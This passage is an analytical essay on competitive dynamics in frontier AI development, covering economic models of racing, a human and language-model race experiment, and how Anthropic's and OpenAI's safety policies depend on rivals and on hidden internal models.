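The 69-month result depends on what Gan calls the value of a month, which is the net reduction in cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the whole period) from one more month of delay. Delay lets developers reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but they also spend longer at that level. At the racing speed, the value of a month is 8.3%, enough to lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. If developers learned nothing from safety research, the value would be negative, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

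Developers accept another month of delay only if its value is high enough. For an industry under a common rule, the value has to exceed the discount rate r, 0.25% a month. The prize gives the industry no reason to hurry, because one of the three wins it in any case. For N racing developers, the bar is:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here κ measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. The bar is higher than r for two reasons. Each developer counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds to the industry, which turns 0.25% into 0.75%. The contest for the prize adds another 7.5%. The table shows what happens when either is taken away. (The 37 months come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the research share.)

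| Situation | Value needed for a month of delay | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but each developer counts all its hazard | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, each developer counts a third | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule. If Gan first makes developers count all their hazard, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger is three times as responsive to every reward for speed, including the prize. When Gan lowers the full-speed probability of catastrophe to 25%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap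 if done first and 20% if done second. Below about 12%, discounting and uncounted hazard would make developers go faster than the model assumes even without a contest. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the probability of such a catastrophe are 5 to 10%, although those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff.

A research share of 0.06% is close to a halt. The takeoff period ends after 69 months only because computing power has grown nearly 3,000-fold by then. That much growth is hard to believe in an industry that has almost stopped doing research. A more modest version of the rule, which can delay the end of the takeoff by no more than a year, allows a research share of 7.7% and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. This result is more useful because a year is about what Amodei asks for.

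### Restraint, openness and audits

One developer slowing down alone achieves far less than the common rule. If it cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. If it cuts only to 10%, its rivals cut only to 46% and the probability is 68%. After a small cut by one developer, the others slow down if the prize is more than three times the value of each company, and speed up if it is less. In Gan's main case the ratio is exactly three, and they do neither. Nobody knows whether the ratio in the real industry is above or below three, so a developer cannot count on its rivals following its example.

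Publishing all capability findings immediately would slow the developers as much as a common rule would. All three developers would work at a single frontier, and none could get ahead. One developer's research would then move the whole industry forward a little. It would add a third as much hazard as if all three had done the research, but it would also bring that developer's own payoff forward by only a third as much. Because both effects shrink by the same factor, the developer would weigh danger against time just as the industry would.

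This result holds only if developers publish all their research immediately. A delay gives the publisher a head start, and keeping research private brings back the contest. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the findings too. In practice, a developer that published everything would be giving its findings to its least careful competitor, so the result is more useful for understanding incentives than for choosing a policy.

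The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September, does not slow any developer in this model because it does not change the rewards for speed. Audits might still reduce risk by making developers do more safety work. If all three raised their safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But they would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, the most that the remaining computing power allows. With a common rule and the same safety share, the probability would be 4%. When Gan instead models more productive safety research, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the improvement.

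### Shorter takeoffs

Gan's appendix varies the length of the takeoff but keeps the contest as strong as in the main case. Racing developers spend 33% of their computing power on research if a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, 50% if it lasts 18, and 95%, the maximum, if it lasts 12 or 9. With a nine-month takeoff they finish in seven months. They slow down less in shorter takeoffs because delay is worth less. The extra safety knowledge from a month of delay removes about 11% of hazard in both the 9-month and the 18-month case. The extra exposure adds back 2.6% in the 18-month case and 6.4% in the 9-month case, where the same total danger is packed into half the time. The net value of a month of delay at 50% research therefore falls from 8.3% to about 4.6%.

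That result assumes that every takeoff carries the same 75% risk at full speed. If a shorter takeoff were less dangerous in total, a month of delay would be worth even less. With the productivity of safety research held fixed, the risk would have to be much higher, roughly 92%, for a month of delay to be worth as much as in the 18-month case. The common rule, by contrast, hardly changes. It stretches the nine-month takeoff to 63 months. Faster technology therefore widens the difference between what developers do alone and what they would choose together.

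For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, 50% research is not an equilibrium at any contest strength, because developers would do better by slowing almost to zero or by going as fast as they can. Gan treats this mainly as a limit of the calibration, but it also suggests that developers have little reason to be moderately cautious in a very fast takeoff.

### How many developers

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that competition makes the race to AGI more dangerous. In their model, companies divide scarce resources between speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom when someone reaches it. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed.

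*Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), an earlier version of the work, describes two opposing effects of having more rivals. Each company has fewer resources and less influence on who wins, which weakens its reason to hurry. But a company bears the consequences of its own carelessness only if it wins, since otherwise the winner's choices determine the risk. More rivals make winning less likely, so each company also has less reason to be careful. On balance, total speed and the probability of catastrophe both rise.

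Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of companies, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for them, but they race anyway. In an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a company suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part in the race, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls such a situation a "suicide region" and derives it for races in which the winner takes nearly everything. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that a high hazard makes racing unsustainable. In their model, both developers earn profits as long as no disaster happens, so even one that has lost its lead has profits to protect.

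Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but that their effect on safety depends on the critical number. When there are fewer companies than that, extra resources make AGI safer, because companies spend part of them on safety; when there are more, they make it more dangerous. AI agents that do research are in effect a large addition to every developer's resources, so this effect could matter more than the number of companies. It is hard to say whether today's four leading developers are above or below the critical number.

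Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier. In that model, two competitors are the worst case, at least when they value winning much less than they fear catastrophe, and adding more makes everyone more careful. The developer with the fewest restrictions determines the risk for all. When that developer has more rivals, loosening its restrictions a little is less likely to change who wins, but it still faces the full increase in danger.

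The disagreement is about how much of its own danger a developer takes into account as rivals multiply. In Gan's model, when each developer's share of the danger shrinks as others enter, the research share rises from 11% with two developers to 50% with three and 95% with four. When each new developer brings its own full source of danger, the incentive to compete peaks at three developers, and each developer may slow down as others enter. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five, because more companies are building dangerous systems. The 2026 models therefore agree that total risk rises with the number of developers, and the case for fewer developers does not depend on each one becoming more reckless.

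### What the models leave out

None of the three 2026 models combines accelerating progress with rivals that respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers respond immediately, but their top speed never changes. Pacing becomes harder to sustain if they see new AI models only after a lag. In Gan's model, progress accelerates, but the developers choose one research share and keep it. Companies also decide only once in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, as they did in an early model of the AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman from 2016. Combining accelerating progress with responsive rivals could matter a lot. Suppose both developers can pace today but expect the top speed to rise so far that only racing will be possible next year. The threat to race forever then deters much less, since both expect to race anyway.

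The developers in these models also agree about the danger, whereas real developers disagree. In the example with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0, a developer that estimates the hazard at 0.4 sees no reason to pace, while one that estimates it at 0.8 would pace if its rival did. The two would fail to coordinate even if they completely trusted each other's honesty. Doubts about a rival's good sense can also prevent coordination. Fudenberg and Koh show in their July paper that if each developer thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both would have preferred to stop.

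Some omissions make the models too pessimistic. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can also delay deployment, because a company may wait to learn from what happens to its rivals. For example, a developer a few weeks behind might let the leader discover the problems first. Fudenberg and Koh and Gan also count only what the companies would lose in a catastrophe. The people who run the companies presumably also want to avoid dying, so they should be willing to slow down at a lower hazard than the formulas give.

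## How one reckless developer changes the choices of the rest

If one company's AI model causes a catastrophe, other companies suffer too, however careful they have been. Many people conclude that the least careful developer able to build a dangerous model determines the risk for everyone.

How much the least careful developer determines the overall risk depends on the danger. For misuse such as making biological weapons, that developer does set the risk. If it lets anyone download a model that can help an amateur make such a weapon, other companies' filters protect almost nobody, because an attacker will use the model without filters.

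Accident risks add up across developers. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that three careful developers each have a 1% chance per year of losing control of a model, and a fourth has a 10% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one developer loses control is 12.7% a year. If the careful three halve their own risk, the total falls only to 11.3%. If they become as reckless as the fourth, it rises to 34%. In this example, the careful developers can reduce the total risk only slightly by being more careful, but they would raise it a great deal by abandoning the caution they already have.

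A reckless rival can lead careful developers to cut their checks, partly because they fear falling behind. OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A rival that doesn't monitor its models can use that computing power for training. Careful developers may also decide that restraint is pointless, which can persuade even people who don't care about profit. If somebody else will soon release a dangerous model anyway, holding back seems to lose the company customers without benefiting the world. Both motives grow stronger with every developer that gives in, because the rest then face one more reckless rival.

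In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 staff of frontier companies described the same pressure, writing that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Gan's model gives their claim some support, since one developer that nearly stopped its research in the model achieved only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

### The time before a reckless rival catches up

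A reckless developer adds none of this danger until it can build a dangerous model. Before then, the leader's caution protects everyone, because nobody else has the capability. The lead that matters is therefore the time before the first reckless rival catches up, which may be much longer than the lead over the nearest rival.

Suppose a leader builds a model that can break into well-defended computer systems. The leader needs three months to put safeguards on the model and help software makers fix the flaws it finds. If the first reckless rival is six months behind, the leader finishes this work three months before the rival has such a model. If progress doubles in speed and the capability lead stays the same, the rival has one after three months, just as the work ends. At four times the original speed, the rival has one after six weeks, with half the work still to do. If the rival instead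 stays six months behind as progress speeds up, the leader still finishes three months ahead.

Faster progress can also bring several developers to the dangerous level in quick succession. Suppose five rivals would have reached it over a year. If the pace doubles and the capability gaps between them stay the same, they reach it within six months. Governments and the other companies then have half as long to learn from each case before the next. A reckless developer that steals the leader's weights can reach that level immediately.

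A short lead also strengthens the argument that restraint is pointless. If a rival will release something similar in six weeks, holding back delays the arrival of that capability by six weeks at most.

### Do people copy a reckless rival?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online to play a simple race game in pairs. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Each player ran a company and, in every round, chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half.

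Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

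Only a player who won or tied the race could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

The expected earnings in the table follow from the rules of the game, and the last column shows what players actually chose from the second round on.

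| Maximum risk | Each player's points if both always choose Safe | Each player's points if both always choose Unsafe | Points for a Safe player whose rival always chooses Unsafe | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 5 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, two players who both stay Safe do far better than two Unsafe players. But a player who stays Safe against an Unsafe rival gets almost nothing. Choosing Unsafe just once is also tempting, because it is enough to beat a rival who never does. In a nine-round race, that one choice brings only a 10% chance of a setback, even in the riskiest version.

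Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the predictions that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's willingness to gamble in a separate task would predict their choices in the race. The data supported neither prediction.

People chose Unsafe more often in the 10% version, which was added later, but this comparison is weak because the versions ran on different dates and South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version. The differences between versions were not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other traits.

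In analyses that the researchers chose after seeing these results, the best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. In one regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. The link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057) in the regression the researchers had planned beforehand, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless anyway.

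The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each further step behind. This association was barely significant in one regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated relationship was reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

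A careful developer watching a reckless one pull away is most like a player who has just chosen Safe while the rival chose Unsafe. The estimated effect of distance on these players was close to zero, so they seem to have reacted more to what the rival did than to how far ahead it was.

### Language models in the same game

A month later, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time on average. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models.

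The rival's previous move was the best predictor of Claude Sonnet 5's choices, as it was for people, but it barely helped predict GPT-5-nano's. In races with three, four and five players, neither of the two models tested became steadily more reckless as the number of rivals grew.

These figures do not reliably measure how cautious each model is. Telling a model to play an executive with a strong taste for risk, instead of a very cautious one, raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues also tested whether another model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the comparison, so it is unclear how well those models understood the game.

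It is hard to draw conclusions about real companies from either study. The biggest difference is that a setback in the game hurts only the player who took the risk, so no player faced a catastrophe caused by a rival. If one player's recklessness could ruin both, players might take more care to avoid causing that, or less care because the rival could ruin them anyway. Neither study varied the speed of progress, and the players were strangers who could not talk to each other and had a few pounds at stake. Still, the experiment with people gives some evidence that recklessness can spread between rivals even when each bears the full risk of its own choices.

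### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Frontier developers have written down how they would react to a reckless rival, and these statements are more direct evidence than a game. The most important change came from Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company's earlier policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

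Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped that commitment. It separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

The protections recommended for AI developers can differ widely from what a developer itself plans to do. For models that could greatly help expert teams create new biological weapons, the recommended security against theft is roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of its models, and to identify the most worrying threats and share them with policymakers.

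An appendix describes three situations in which Anthropic makes commitments about highly capable models or better safeguards:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as long as it needs to make a strong case that the risk is contained. This holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."
- **All competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety case, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it can.
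- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will "not necessarily delay" its models to do so.

The appendix does not commit Anthropic to a delay in a close race with one reckless competitor, the case that worries people most. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. The company wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

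An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Semafor also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

Faster progress makes the promised delays less likely to apply. The first two conditions both depend on what competitors will "soon" have. If rivals need fewer months to catch up, the conditions cover more of them, so Anthropic is less often clearly ahead and more companies have to prove that they are careful. If each rival has an independent 90% chance of making a strong safety case, the chance that all of them succeed is 73% with three rivals and 53% with six. Anthropic and OpenAI were tied on Epoch's index in late November,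 so Anthropic would have struggled to show a clear lead from public scores.

Uncertainty also favours going ahead, because if Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals have or how careful they are, neither condition is met and the appendix does not require it to wait. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies.

In April, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps that sentence and the three situations. It also says a model counts as highly capable if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. The promises to delay therefore apply only when progress has become,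 or is about to become, very fast.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the company releases a model with what it calls High capability in a dangerous area. At the next level, Critical, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the framework's section on marginal risk allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

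OpenAI was still applying this framework in September 2026, when it classified Astra as its first model with Critical hacking ability and announced stronger safeguards for the model in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, so the clause may change. Google DeepMind was vaguer in its February 2025 framework, saying that whether it adopted its own measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

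A clause like OpenAI's makes sense for misuse, because once anyone can download a model with a dangerous ability, strict filters on a similar model protect few people. It makes less sense for accidents, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make one's own model safer. Measuring each change against the risk that already exists is also a problem, because ten companies could each add a risk too small to count as meaningful and together add a large one.

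### The objections to Anthropic's change

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth anything. He also asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

The objection about precedent is strong. Anthropic gave up its promise before the situation meant to justify this had arisen. Other developers can now cite Anthropic when they weaken their own policies, and Anthropic can cite them. OpenAI's clause is easier to defend on this point because it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous model.

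In Anthropic's defence, the old promise was valuable only if the company would have kept it. A pledge that executives expect to abandon under pressure falsely reassures the public. According to Semafor, a board member described the new approach as more flexible than tying the company to the mast. But people tie themselves to a mast because they expect to be tempted later, and a company would be most tempted to skip its checks in a close race.

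Conditional promises can also help. If developers are in a coordination game, as Fudenberg and Koh found for some hazards, a believable promise to match careful rivals gives those rivals a reason to be careful. Anthropic's second commitment is such a promise, but it applies only if every relevant competitor is careful, so a single reckless one cancels it. A promise to match the precautions of most competitors would be harder to cancel, though Anthropic would lose more when one of them cheated.

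### Does a careful company do more good in front?

Anthropic's argument against pausing alone assumes that a careful company does more good at the front than behind. This is clearly right in one respect, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a careful company that is behind cannot stop others from building a dangerous AI system by declining to build one itself.

However, a company that races to stay ahead may also speed up everyone else. Suppose a reckless developer would reach a dangerous capability in 24 months if a careful one held back. If the careful developer races, it gets there in 12 months, and the reckless one copies its methods, distils its models and arrives in 18. The careful developer then has six months to study its model and prepare defences before the reckless one catches up, but the reckless one also arrives six months sooner than it would have. Racing is worthwhile only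 if the benefit of six months of preparation with the model outweighs the combined harm of losing six months and risking accidents at the careful developer.

That is possible, because researchers may learn much more from a dangerous model than from speculation about one. But if the reckless developer stays only three months behind, it arrives in 15 months, so the world gains three months with the model and loses nine without it. The best open model is now about three months behind the best closed one. If reckless developers can follow that closely, the argument for staying in front is weak.

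The argument also works for only one company at a time. OpenAI and Anthropic can each believe that its own lead makes the world safer. If both speed up for that reason, neither gains a lead over the other, and both reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

There is some evidence that developers can spread safety practices by setting an example. In October 2024, Anthropic introduced regular reports on its models' dangerous capabilities and its safeguards. Six months later, OpenAI adopted similar reports, and its *Preparedness Framework* notes the parallel with Anthropic's policy. Company safety frameworks also provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI.

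Anthropic set that example while it was behind OpenAI, whose o1-mini, released the month before, outscored all of Anthropic's models at the time on Epoch's index. A company apparently needs to be close enough to the front for its rivals to take it seriously, but it does not need to be first. A company also gives up less by publishing a report than by delaying a model, so rivals' willingness to copy the reports is weak evidence that they would copy a pause. Even this easier step took about six months to spread, much longer than a leading model typically stays on top of Epoch's index.

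## How hidden progress breeds suspicion

Anthropic's promises to delay depend on facts about its rivals that it often cannot check. This is a problem even if every competitor wants to slow down. Suppose two developers would each stop if the other did, but neither can see the other's newest models. Each then has reason to keep going, because its rival may be pressing ahead in secret and would not see it stop, so would not follow.

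Fudenberg and Koh work out the second reason in their July paper. A developer that stops first loses profit, because its technology stays the same while its rival's improves. It also stays exposed to disaster, because the rival is still advancing the frontier. Both problems last until the rival finds out and stops too. If finding out takes long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, even for developers who would certainly stop if they could watch each other.

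### What outsiders cannot see

Frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Exact dates are scarce, but OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before releasing GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In August 2025, just after the launch of GPT-5, *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) noted that OpenAI had another model that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but would not be released for months. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also appear to have used Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before releasing them.

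Two gaps from 2026 have firmer dates. On April 7, Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that had found serious flaws in widely used software. Nine weeks later, on June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, according to its launch announcement. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after finding evidence that the model had critical hacking ability. Both gaps are minimums, because staff presumably had the models earlier.

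If a developer's public scores lag its private progress by three months, about three and a half points of progress on Epoch's index stay hidden at the old trend of 14 points a year, and seven at twice that pace. Anthropic and OpenAI could have equal public scores while one is well ahead in private without the other knowing.

The lag between building a model and releasing it may also grow. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 20 participants clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and only 20% expected a public release. One participant thought a company would keep its best model and distil it into cheaper ones for customers, partly so that rivals could not distil the original. Delaney and Acharya argue that a company has little reason to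 sell competitors a tool that would speed up their research. If they are right, the lag will grow just as each month of it starts to hide more progress.

Even after releasing a model, a company may give its own staff a version with extra capabilities or fewer safety filters. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that outsiders need to know how much autonomy models have inside a company and what controls apply to them, whether or not the public can use the same models. Rivals cannot see which research methods produced a gain, how a company divides its computing power between research and customers, or how much of it goes to safety. An agreement to slow down would probably have to cover at least some of these things.

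METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how much access an outsider needs to assess companies' internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast they were progressing. But any company could have withdrawn without public notice, and each could remove private details from the published report. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capability or safety, so the report was little help to a participant trying to judge whether a particular rival was being careful.

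### A lead built in secret

In their September paper, Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag to their pacing game, in which two developers keep level with a safety threshold that rises at speed g. The lag, L, is the time between a model's internal use and the moment outsiders can see what it can do. Until then, the model earns no profit and creates no danger.

Suppose the lag is three months and one developer secretly starts racing on January 1. Until April 1, its rival sees only models that keep to the agreed pace. Then the first of the faster models comes out and the rival starts racing too, but the rival's own faster models reach customers only from July 1. After that, both improve at the top speed, v, so the gap between them never closes. The developer that broke the agreement keeps a lead of:

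unseen lead = (v − g) × L

Fudenberg and Koh set the top speed, v, to 1, but their formula also works for other speeds. If the agreed pace, g, is 0.5 and v is 1, in units of capability per month, the cheating developer gains 1.5 units over a three-month lag. If v doubles to 2, it gains 4.5. The lead triples because only the speed above the agreed pace adds to it, and that has risen from 0.5 to 1.5. If safety work also doubled in speed, raising g to 1, the lead would only double, to 3. If g stayed at 0.5, the developers would have to cut the lag to one month to keep the lead at 1.5.

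A bigger lead makes cheating more tempting, but the danger that comes with it also counts. For a constant hazard λ above the threshold, and with v free to vary, the paper's formula for the value of cheating becomes:

value of cheating = 1/a − e^(−aL) × (1/a − 1/b)

a = r − αv + βg + λ

b = r − (α − β)v + λ

As before, r is the discount rate, α is how fast a developer's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how fast that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. Cheating would be worth 1/b, the same as racing together, if the rival responded immediately, and 1/a if the rival never responded. A longer lag before the rival responds moves the value of cheating from 1/b towards 1/a. Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), and the longest lag at which it holds is the one that makes cheating worth the same amount.

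The table gives that longest lag for the values used earlier (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3). The unit of time is arbitrary, so the pattern matters more than the figures.

| Constant hazard | Top speed 1 | Top speed 1.2 | Top speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | pacing impossible | pacing impossible |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.06 | pacing impossible |
| 1.0 | any lag | 0.21 | pacing impossible |
| 2.0 | any lag | any lag | 0.15 |
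| 3.0 | any lag | any lag | any lag |

At a hazard of 0.8, raising the top speed by only 20% shortens the longest lag from 0.35 to 0.06. At a hazard of 2, developers can pace in complete secrecy at the lowest speed, but they need fairly prompt disclosure at twice that speed.

The lag matters only between the two cutoffs of the original game. Below the lower cutoff, the table shows that pacing is impossible, and developers would race even if they could see each other's progress. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing works with any lag, and each developer stays on the threshold without needing to watch its rival.

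Between the cutoffs, developers can suspect each other even if neither bears any ill will. Once the lag is too long, each can work out that a sensible rival would cheat, and so expects it to. Shortening the lag, for instance through an embedded evaluator, removes that temptation but does not guarantee restraint, because both developers racing is an equilibrium at every lag.

The model probably understates the problem, because a secret AI model can help to build the next one long before customers see it, so an unseen lead could grow faster and faster. But secrets can leak. According to *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), OpenAI reports that it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of an outside breakthrough. Rumours shorten the lag before rivals learn of progress, but they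 can be wrong. Where pacing depends on the threat to race forever, a false rumour could start that race even though nobody had cheated.

### Waiting for the other to stop

Secrecy does little harm in one example from Fudenberg and Koh's July paper. If racing continues, disaster comes after one unit of time on average. Yet racing forever is an equilibrium only if news that one developer has stopped takes more than 15 units on average to reach its rival. The developers in the example are patient, and permanent safety is worth about 10 per unit of current profit, compared with 1.2 from racing, so it is worth stopping even if the rival takes a long time to notice.

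Secrecy is more harmful when developers doubt each other's good sense. Suppose each thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is the kind of developer that would ever stop. With the same numbers, faster news then first makes things worse:

- If news takes more than about 2.3 units on average, both stopping immediately is an equilibrium, because waiting for proof that the rival has stopped would take too long.
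- If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, nobody ever stops. Waiting for proof is now cheap enough that each developer prefers to wait, and neither is confident enough to go first.
- If it takes less than about 0.6 units, going first can pay, since a willing rival would soon follow.

A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore destroy restraint that worse monitoring allowed, but only when trust is very low. If each developer thinks the rival is as likely to stop as not, and news takes about 0.6 units to arrive, the chance that two developers willing to stop will race forever is below 1%.

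Even developers who trust each other completely will overrun a little. Each would like to stop second, so both may continue past the point where they would have stopped if they could see each other. When detection is fast, the expected overrun has an upper limit roughly proportional to the average detection delay. The overrun consists of capability gained during that delay, so doubling the speed of development roughly doubles the limit.

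### When knowing more makes a race worse

Greater visibility into AI progress has mostly helped so far, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The enmity e ranges from 0, when teams don't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than reducing safety does.

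Armstrong and his co-authors compare three conditions:

- **No information.** Teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. All choose the same safety, μ/(en), or 1 if that is lower.
- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses x/(en − e + 1), or 1 if that is lower. Strong teams can afford to be careful, while weak ones gamble.
- **Public information.** Everyone knows everyone's capability. The leader chooses Δ/e, or 1 if that is lower, where Δ is its margin over the second team.

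In the public case, the leader's choice of safety depends on what the second team could gain by overtaking. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team must set its own safety just below s − Δ to win, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. The two payoffs are equal when s is Δ/e, so a leader more careful than that would tempt the second team to overtake. With an enmity of 1 and a margin of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

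For two teams with an enmity of 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

With private information, a disaster is likely only if the winner is weak, which means every team is weak, but with public information, it is likely whenever the top two teams are close, however capable they are. Close races are more common than races in which everyone is weak, so public information is more dangerous when skill matters a lot.

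Adding teams usually increases the danger. Under public information with μ at 2, the probability of disaster rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five. The exception is when information is private and skill matters a great deal, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With μ at 8, the probability of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 1.6% with five.

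Public information can also be safer than private information when teams are less hostile. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, the probability of disaster is 42% if capabilities are public and 56% if they are private.

### How much a small lead decides

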